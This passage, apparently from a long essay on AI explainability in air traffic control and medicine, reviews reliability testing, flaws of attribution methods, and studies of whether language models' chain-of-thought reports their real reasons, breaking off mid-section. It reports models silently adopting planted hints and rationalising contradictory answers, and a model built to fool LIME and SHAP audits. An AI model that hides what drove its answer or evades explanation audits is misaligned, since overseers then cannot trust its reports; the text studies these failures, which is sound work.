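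Grote's main objection to London is that the results of AI trials don't transfer as well as the results of drug trials. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another, but an AI system may fail if the second hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's definition of reliability too weak, because it requires only that a reliable model be right more often than an unreliable one. A model slightly better than a bad one could meet that definition.

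Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues object in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that having good reason to believe an output is not enough reason to act on it. A patient might reasonably refuse surgery even if a model is right that it would add a year to their life. This objection is strong for choices that depend on a patient's values, but weaker when two aircraft are converging and everyone wants the same result.

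*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What evidence of reliability consists of

EASA calls much of this evidence "learning assurance". Engineers can trace each requirement for conventional aviation software to the code that fulfils it. They can't do that with a trained network, so EASA asks for evidence about the data too, including how developers selected and labelled it and whether it represents real conditions. EASA also asks for tests of performance and robustness, control over later changes, and monitoring once the system is in use.

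All of this applies within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions the system is meant for. For the conflict detector, that might be certain altitudes, traffic levels and types of radar. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system should *not* be used for, and whether the tests include abnormal and borderline conditions. Struck and colleagues tested the seizure score on adults with at least 12 hours of recording and excluded patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest, so a doctor who used it on such a patient would have no evidence for the percentages.

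Developers can extend a range by testing. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the seizure score on short recordings, mostly of 20 to 30 minutes. A seizure followed within a day in 12% of the cases that scored 1 and in all five that scored 4 or more, though five cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

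Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. If a detector makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than one conflict in 100,000, a developer would need to test it on about 300,000 conflicts without a miss.

A high overall accuracy can also hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose the detector is right 99% of the time in normal traffic but only half the time when storms divert flights, which happens in 2% of cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 98%, yet the controller can't rely on it during a storm. Developers therefore have to test each part of the range of conditions separately.

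Once the system is in use, a monitor can check whether inputs fall outside the range. The simplest monitors compare each input with the highest and lowest values in the training data. They miss unusual combinations, such as a speed and an altitude that are each normal but never occur together, so better monitors measure how far the inputs as a whole are from the training cases.

The system can also report its confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the outputs given 70% confidence turn out to be right. For the seizure score, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk was 4.0 percentage points, within Struck and colleagues' five-point limit. But the score slightly understated the risk at every total from 1 upwards, where the new patients had more seizures than predicted.

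A useful risk score has to be well calibrated and also separate patients at high risk from those at low risk, as 2HELPS2B does. About 22% of the patients had a seizure, so a score that gave everyone a risk of 22% would have been perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Whether this output is one of the wrong ones

Even if the detector is right 98% of the time, an air traffic controller still has to decide whether to act on the advisory on the screen, which may be among the 2% it gets wrong. Grote raises this objection to London and compares it to a familiar problem with drug trials, which measure a treatment's average effect and may not show what is best for one patient.

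Defenders of tested performance can reply that calibrated confidence and out-of-range warnings do give operators information about the individual case. A doctor who sees a risk of 4% for one patient and 75% for another learns something about each patient. An out-of-range warning likewise applies to the traffic on the screen at that moment.

The reply is good but limited, because a confidence figure is still an average over a group, though a smaller one. Half of the patients who score 3 are expected to have a seizure, but the doctor can't tell from the score which patients will.

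Warnings also fail when something changes that the system can't detect. The network described earlier favoured left turns because of a military training area that had since closed. The aircraft tracks would look normal, so a monitor would not flag them. The network's confidence would also be high, because thousands of earlier flights had turned left.

Something similar can happen in medicine. Grote describes models that appeared to detect Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays, although many relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model's calibration could look excellent on X-rays from the same hospitals. But its confidence figures might be badly wrong at another hospital, and there might be no warning if the new X-rays looked ordinary.

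A cautious monitor has the opposite fault. At a hospital in Thailand, a system for detecting eye disease could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting. Declining to grade a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without a result.

Readable models would help with the closed training area. Anyone who checked the rules could find the one that favours left turns on that route and delete it, though they would probably have to do so before the shift. Readability helps less with a single case. A judge who applies the three-rule list to a man of 19 knows exactly why it predicts arrest, but still doesn't know whether the police will arrest him.

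Sometimes a separate check on the output is possible. A conventional program could project both aircraft's paths after the recommended turn and block any advisory that left less than five miles between them. This would catch many unsafe turns, however the network produced them, but it would not find conflicts the network had missed. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools used by aviation organisations. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification.

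## Do computed explanations describe the model correctly?

An air traffic service can check a recommended turn by projecting both aircraft's paths, but it can't check an explanation directly, because nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare it with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They change something that should alter the explanation, such as the network itself, and see whether the explanation changes, or they change something that should make no difference and see whether the explanation stays the same. Feature attributions, including saliency maps, often fail these tests, though some methods do much worse than others.

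### One alarm, three baselines

Take the alarm that sounds only if closing speed is high and separation is falling. Changing its baseline from (0,0) to (0,1) moves all the credit to closing speed. Separation is already falling at the new baseline, so restoring its real value changes nothing:

φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

A third baseline, (1,0), gives all the credit to separation instead.

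| Baseline | What the attribution compares the real traffic with | Closing speed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Slow traffic at a steady distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | Aircraft drawing together slowly | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | A high closing speed at a steady distance | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three rows correctly answers a different question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question is being answered. The paper also warns about baselines that never occur in reality, and the third row's baseline is close to that. But a control-room display would probably show only the numbers, without the baselines. A controller who read "closing speed: 100%" might conclude that separation didn't matter, although the alarm would stop if separation stopped falling.

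Averaging over many baselines makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary, but the attributions still depend on which cases are included. Suppose that 80% of the past traffic at one control centre was slow and steady, and 20% was drawing together slowly. The average attributions are 0.6 for closing speed and 0.4 for separation. At a second centre, where the split was even, they are 0.75 and 0.25. Controllers at the two centres could then see the same aircraft and hear the same alarm but read different explanations. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several averaging schemes and proposes starting instead from a point where the model's output is as uncertain as possible.

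The way inputs are measured can affect an explanation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues shifted every input by a constant without affecting the network's output, yet some saliency maps changed. An aviation equivalent would be measuring altitude from the runway instead of from sea level. If the baseline is an altitude of zero, the attribution would then compare the aircraft's altitude with the runway's instead of with sea level.

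The choice of baseline has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs with three common baselines. On a standard test of faithfulness, the method scored 0.16 with a blank image, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own variant varied less, scoring between 0.31 and 0.35.

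### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map of the reasons for its output should change completely.

Maps made from plain gradients changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers. But Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, produced almost the same map with either set of weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a network. Maps from Integrated Gradients partly changed. The outline of a bird stayed visible, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became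 scrambled. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed the change.

The team also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but classified new ones no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it might for a network that had learned to classify digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the verdict on particular methods by pointing out that the test depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the answer. The study did not dispute that a map should depend on the model.

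The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a network for medical images and compared its built-in explanations before and after. Their similarity was 0.963 on one measure, where 1 means identical. But the tenth of the image marked as most important overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce. The explanation therefore seems unaffected by the change if judged by the first measure, although the second clearly shows an effect.

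Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether a map can reveal what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

- In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
- In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no clue at all.
- In the third, it never appeared.

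The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark as a clue. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. On the same test pictures, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the picture accounted for 45–67% of the variation in that area's importance, compared with only 2–3% for whether the watermark had been a clue or decoration in training.

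The second version provides stronger evidence against the methods than the third. The third version's networks did worse on pictures with watermarks, so the watermark probably affected their output, and a map that highlighted it may have been right. Watermarks hardly affected the accuracy of the second version's networks, yet the methods gave the watermark nearly as much importance as they did for networks that relied on it. An engineer would have learned almost nothing from these maps about whether a network was using the watermark.

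The methods seemed to respond mostly to bright or sharply outlined parts of the picture. When Clark and colleagues stored dark pixels as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less importance instead of more. These results are more worrying for medical scans than for a conflict detector, where they may not apply because a table of speeds and altitudes has no outlines.

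### Faults that nobody is looking for

Defenders of attribution methods often cite the faults these methods have exposed, such as the reliance on the word "Posting" in the program that sorted posts about religion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this ability on faults they had planted. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of young children, so that a network for estimating bone age learned to associate the tag with youth. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its estimate to the youngest group more than 85% of the time.

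The attribution maps helped reveal a network's reliance on the tag when the researchers knew about the tag and examined X-rays that contained it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map that highlighted only the tag. But maps for sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the methods tended to wrongly suggest that these networks relied on it. The methods were poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it, and they did not reliably reveal reliance on the tag when the X-rays lacked it.

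The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations caused some doubt but didn't lead people to reject it. Only one group gave a median rating of 2. The researchers had warned that group about possible faults and given it a method that tests a network for a concept the user names in advance.

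*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates that even better saliency maps can't reveal some errors. Its network learned to recognise sheep by a small patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. When the network misclassified a picture without the patch, a saliency map could only highlight what was in the picture, so it could not reveal the network's reliance on the patch. Similarly, the network in the military training area case favours left turns because of closed airspace that no longer appears in the data, so an attribution could only credit something else. The paper recommends tracing such errors back to the training data.

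Some more recent results are positive. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some post-hoc methods may detect faults that nobody has named in advance. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading sounds in training recordings, and their models learned to rely on four. An explanation-based search clearly identified three of the four, described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous noise, and raised no false alarms. Such a search looks for patterns across many recordings, so a developer can run it but an operator faced with a single output can't.

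### Methods that contradict each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to the same outputs. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 most important words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists. On a network that predicts COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. Too little sampling can't explain this, because the team computed Shapley values for that network from all 128 subsets of the facts.

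Agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of photographs similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

Of 25 data scientists the team interviewed, 21 had often met such conflicts at work. In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation better fitted their intuition, which is worrying because choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. The survey also produced the widely quoted figure that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve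 them. That figure represents 12 of the 14 people who said they encountered the problem.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because they measure different things. For instance, when a risk score has levelled off near its maximum, closing speed can have a gradient close to zero but a large Shapley value. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) recommends checking further when methods strongly disagree, and adds that methods that agree can all be wrong.

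Some instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose closing speed and the rate at which separation shrinks almost always rise together. Two equally accurate networks could learn from the same data, one relying more on the first input and the other more on the second. Faithful rankings would then differ between the networks, but stability requires the same ranking for both. Calling the two inputs a tie would avoid this conflict, but a complete ranking doesn't allow ties.

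A supplier could therefore retrain the conflict detector and get the same advice for a different main reason, with both the old and new explanations true. Controllers would probably think something had gone wrong. A display could avoid the problem by treating the two inputs as one, but it would show less detail.

### Inputs that never occur in real traffic

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which would never occur in practice. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can respond one way to real cases and another way to these artificial ones. A dishonest supplier could therefore sell a biased model whose explanations looked innocent, because they would describe its behaviour on the artificial cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an air traffic service has more reason to worry about errors in the explanations of honestly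 built models. For example, an altered input might combine a high closing speed with a steady distance. The network was never trained on that combination, so its output may be arbitrary, but the attribution is still calculated partly from it.

Methods that use only realistic combinations of inputs can instead credit inputs that the model ignores. Suppose the alarm depends on closing speed alone, but in past traffic separation fell when, and only when, closing speed was high. Falling separation then implies a high closing speed, so a Shapley value based on realistic combinations gives the two inputs equal credit. Developers therefore have to choose between testing the model on unrealistic inputs and crediting inputs that it ignores. The two approaches are certain to agree only when the inputs are independent, and speeds, altitudes and distances seldom are.

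### When an attribution is no better than a guess

A controller cannot safely infer from a high positive attribution for closing speed that a higher speed would raise the risk, though the inference is natural. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

For example, suppose a model's only input is closing speed, and its risk score is 0.6 at the present speed and 0.2 on average over the baseline. The attributions must add up to the difference, so closing speed gets 0.4 whether a slightly higher speed would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

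The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets what it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The question is about changes within some range around the present input, and the baseline includes cases outside that range.
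- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to combine almost any behaviour inside the range with almost any behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size do.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a higher speed would raise the risk. Let sensitivity be the chance of a correct answer when the truth is yes, and specificity the chance when it is no, each for the least favourable model. Then, however the person interprets the attribution,

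specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so the theorem rules out any guarantee of doing better than guessing. This limit applies to the worst-case network, and attributions may be wrong less than half the time on real ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, which suggest that attributions are not much more reliable for real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

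*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found something similar inside a language model. Researchers altered 116 internal features and measured the effects. The size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

Despite the theorem, gradients do answer questions about sufficiently tiny changes, and all these methods work if the model is linear. Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the question directly by rerunning the model with the input changed. In one example, they wanted to know whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of such cases without false alarms. Done one after another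 at 27 milliseconds each, those runs would take nine minutes. The narrower question of whether the advice would change without one particular aircraft takes only one extra run.

### Credit for inputs that make no difference

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticised Shapley values on different grounds. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. One of their examples works like an alarm that sounds if an aircraft is climbing with traffic above it, or descending with traffic below it. Suppose the aircraft is climbing, with nothing above and something below. The alarm stays silent, and would do so whether or not there was traffic below, so the input for traffic below is irrelevant by their definition.

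Huang and Marques-Silva represent an absent input by averaging over both its possible values. Traffic below then contributes only if the calculation includes it before the fact that the aircraft is climbing. It adds 0.25 if it comes first (weight ⅓) or straight after "nothing above" (weight ⅙), and nothing in every other order. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.25 × (⅓ + ⅙) = 0.125.

| Input | Needed to guarantee silence? | Shapley value |
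|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Yes | −0.25 |
| Nothing above | Yes | −0.375 |
| Traffic below | No | +0.125 |

The values correctly add up to −0.5, the difference between the alarm's output of 0 and its average output of 0.5. But if a display listed traffic below as a factor, the controller would look at an aircraft that had no bearing on the alarm. The third value could be defended as a measure of how traffic below affects the alarm on average when nobody knows whether the aircraft is climbing, but the controller has that information.

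*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a worse example, a decision tree in which an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of inputs. In the examples in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), a relevant input scores zero while the irrelevant ones don't. Most of these models are small, constructed examples. Huang and Marques-Silva found such cases common among the models they examined, but nobody seems to know how common they are in working systems.

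*The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores to remove the fault. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) builds scores directly from the minimal sets, so that an irrelevant input always gets zero. However, the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Explanations with a guarantee

A minimal set of inputs can serve as an explanation by itself. For the alarm above, the explanation would be, "The aircraft is climbing and nothing is above it, so the alarm stays silent." A program proves that no change to the remaining inputs could alter the output. This method avoids sampling error and doesn't require choosing a baseline. The proof shows that the listed inputs are enough to determine the output, but not how the model combines them.

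The main drawback of these explanations is the time they take to compute. According to *FAME* (2026), programs can find them efficiently for some simple kinds of model, but the problem is hard for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks. A standard approach uses a verification program to check, one input at a time, whether the output could change if that input were free to vary. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, a leading tool, needs one such check for every input, which for a photograph means every pixel.

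Newer methods are faster, but still too slow for live work on large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) computed explanations up to ten times faster on small networks. On networks with tens of millions of weights, an explanation still took about an hour per image, even though those networks were trained to be easy to verify. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also reports much better efficiency, but its method depends on the same verification programs, which can't yet handle the most advanced models.

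Some operational models are much smaller, such as Project Bluebird's air traffic agent, which has about 8,320 parameters. A guaranteed explanation of its output might take far less than an hour, though the project's case study did not test this. Even a few minutes would be too long for a controller to wait.

### Disagreement about the tests themselves

Most of these results depend on measures of faithfulness, which also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common ones. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the inputs named in the explanation are removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those inputs are kept, and a small fall is good. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict the effects of many changes to the input.

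Suppose an explanation names only closing speed, with both conditions present and an absent input set to 0. The first two measures give opposite verdicts on it, for either kind of alarm:

| Alarm | Remove closing speed (comprehensiveness) | Keep only closing speed (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both conditions | Output falls by 1: good | Output falls by 1: bad |
| Needs either condition | No fall: bad | No fall: good |

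Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that developers have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. A controller who wants to know what would stop the alarm needs an explanation that scores well on comprehensiveness. An investigator who asks whether closing speed alone justified the alarm should use sufficiency.

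Tests that remove inputs also need a baseline, meaning a value to replace what was removed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on two popular tests of this kind depends heavily on which baseline is used. The choice of baseline therefore affects both the explanations and the tests used to evaluate them.

One remedy is to build artificial data for which the right answer is known, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does. Its framework can remove an input without creating unrealistic cases. It also distinguishes the features that determine the outcome from those the model uses, which many studies confuse. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison by Saporta and colleagues in which seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest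 X-rays. Some of those maps may have misrepresented the network, but a faithful map would also differ from a radiologist's markings if the network was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a more practical definition. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effect of certain changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training covered changes of that kind. A developer who adopts this definition has to specify the changes and the tolerance, so others can repeat the test. EASA's one-sentence requirement that explanations be valid doesn't specify either of these.

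### What counts as reliable enough

For debugging, an explanation only has to suggest faults worth investigating. If it points to a hospital tag, an engineer can remove the tag, rerun the network and check the suspicion within minutes. A method that found three out of four faults would be very useful, and even one with many false alarms might be worth running. It is dangerous to treat a clean result as proof that the network is sound, because attribution methods can miss faults that nobody suspected.

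A later review needs a higher standard, because its conclusions may determine who is blamed. Investigators who want to know why a system recommended a turn have weeks, so they can apply several methods, try different baselines and wait an hour for a guaranteed explanation. They should confirm any claim that affects their findings by changing the input and rerunning the model. To do this, they need the exact model version and inputs, which the air traffic service must have saved. A second team should then be able to get the same result. If two methods give conflicting explanations, the investigators can report both and state which question each one answers.

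A controller with under a minute can do none of this, so the developer has to do the checking beforehand. By the same rule as for the detector, 3,000 independent tests without a failure would show that explanations are wrong in no more than about one case in 1,000. But a controller most needs a true explanation when the advice is wrong, so testing on ordinary traffic isn't enough. If 2% are wrong, the developer would have to collect about 150,000 advisories to get 3,000 wrong ones.

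None of the attribution methods in these studies has passed a test like that. A narrower message, which says only that the recommendation would change without a particular input, could largely avoid the need for one. For example, the program could check the message "Without aircraft B, the system would not recommend this turn" by removing aircraft B and rerunning the model before showing it. If the recommendation stayed the same, the program would suppress the message. The check would usually take a fraction of a second, and every message shown would be true of the model. The controller would still have to judge whether aircraft B is a good reason to turn.

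## Do language models report their own reasons correctly?

A message that names one aircraft is easy to check, but newer tools produce whole paragraphs of explanation. Suppose a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, drafts the controller's advisory. It might write that the turn keeps the first aircraft behind crossing traffic, that a climb would take longer, and that the wind favours a left turn. This reads like a colleague's reasoning, and many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that, among papers that used such written reasoning, 17 of 27 on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 on medical AI presented it as a way to interpret the model.

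Experiments show that a model's written reasoning often leaves out something that decided the answer, and is occasionally a rationalisation. It is most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps.

### Reasons written before the answer and after it

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text so far. If it writes its working before the answer, the working becomes part of the input to the answer and can influence it. Researchers call this working a chain of thought.

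If the controller instead asks "Why that turn?" after the model has recommended it, the reply can't have influenced the recommendation. The model produces the reply from the preceding text, much as it would produce reasons for a turn that someone else had chosen. The reply may be correct, but nothing in the process ensures that.

Some tools use a language model to describe the output of a different system, such as a conflict detector. The language model has only the information that the designers pass to it. Given just the traffic and the recommended turn, it could write a sensible reason for almost any turn.

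Even when a model writes out its working before its answer, the working doesn't necessarily cause the answer. The model still takes the question as input when it computes the answer, so something in the question can affect the answer directly without appearing in the working.

### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions to push models towards particular answers, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the cause. The writer nostalgebraist describes the logic of the test in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*: if the answer changes but the written reasoning contains no trace of what changed it, the influence must have bypassed that reasoning.

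In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

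Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the working acknowledges the hint.

Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the working acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

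| What the hint claimed | Working acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The top two hints are the most likely to have equivalents in live work. A doctor might type "I think this is pneumonia" before asking for a diagnosis, and a controller's tool might have its own previous advisory in its input. The model could then agree with the doctor, or with its earlier advisory, and give reasons that look independent.

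These percentages are uncertain, partly because they depend heavily on the scoring method. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, probably because the hints were more explicit and the scoring was more generous. The model may also have changed. The 53.9% for the professor's opinion comes from a language model that judged whether the working depended on the hint, while a second method, which started by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 97.3%. No model reached 100% overall with either method.

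Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one, though any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, many of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, including more than half in some models.

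They are right that leaving something out is different from making something up. But the omission matters to an operator, because in these tests the missing item was usually the reason the answer changed. A controller who reads three true and relevant considerations, but not that the model was repeating a supervisor's guess, will think the advice has more support than it does.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

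People rarely plant hints in real questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same fault in ordinary ones. They asked models thousands of questions in two opposite forms, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again, which is wrong. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was inclined towards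 "no" and produced an argument to fit.

The team counted a pair only if the model was far more accurate on one version than on the other and its answers to that type of question generally leaned towards yes or towards no. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini failed on 13% of the 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs. Most of the written reasoning from these models, which are now old, was therefore free of this fault.

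An innocent explanation for the failures is that different wording might lead the model to recall different facts. In most of the failed pairs, the model did change its facts, for instance by giving two release dates for one film. But in a typical model, 18% of failures involved the same facts and a different argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

A developer could use reversed questions to test an operational tool before anyone relies on it. If an assistant at Alicante's control tower recommended landing flight A before flight B, and on another run gave equally fluent reasons for landing B first, its reasons would deserve little weight. The method works only for questions with a clear opposite, and a sepsis warning has no obvious one.

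### When the model has to write out the steps

The hints in these tests were easy to use. A network can use "the answer is C" without writing anything, but if it has to multiply two long numbers to find the hinted answer, it may need to write out the intermediate results.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, gave the models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues required arithmetic or counting the letters in a phrase. The problems had whole-number answers and were not multiple-choice, because guessing can distort multiple-choice tests. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 multiple-choice questions twice, without clues, and the model got 52 wrong the first time but 16 of those right the second time. If the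 second attempt had included a clue, a researcher might have concluded that the model used it for those 16 answers without saying so.

METR examined 21,272 transcripts in which the models could not have used the clue without writing out their working. Only three plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue. This standard is looser than Young's, because a model that showed the multiplication but attributed the numbers to a dream would pass. METR also used an unnatural prompt to push the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and this prompt may have led them to disclose more in their working than usual.

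Dhoot ran a similar comparison in 2026 on 11 models, including more recent ones, with 60 questions for each. Every model silently adopted the answer suggested by a simple hint more often than it would have chosen that answer without the hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points. This doesn't prove that models are more open about hard tasks, because they may have been unable to work out some of these hints or may not have tried.

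Dhoot also measured how much each model needs its working for a task:

need = accuracy with written working − accuracy when it must answer at once

Most of the models needed to write out their working to multiply long numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. An air traffic service could therefore test a tool and find its working informative, then lose that benefit when the supplier installs a more capable model that no longer needs to write out the steps. The new model might still write them out, since models in this study often wrote out steps they could have skipped, but the service would have to repeat the test after each update.

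### Changing one line of the working

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct working from small open models, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The results for one of them, Gemma 2, were:

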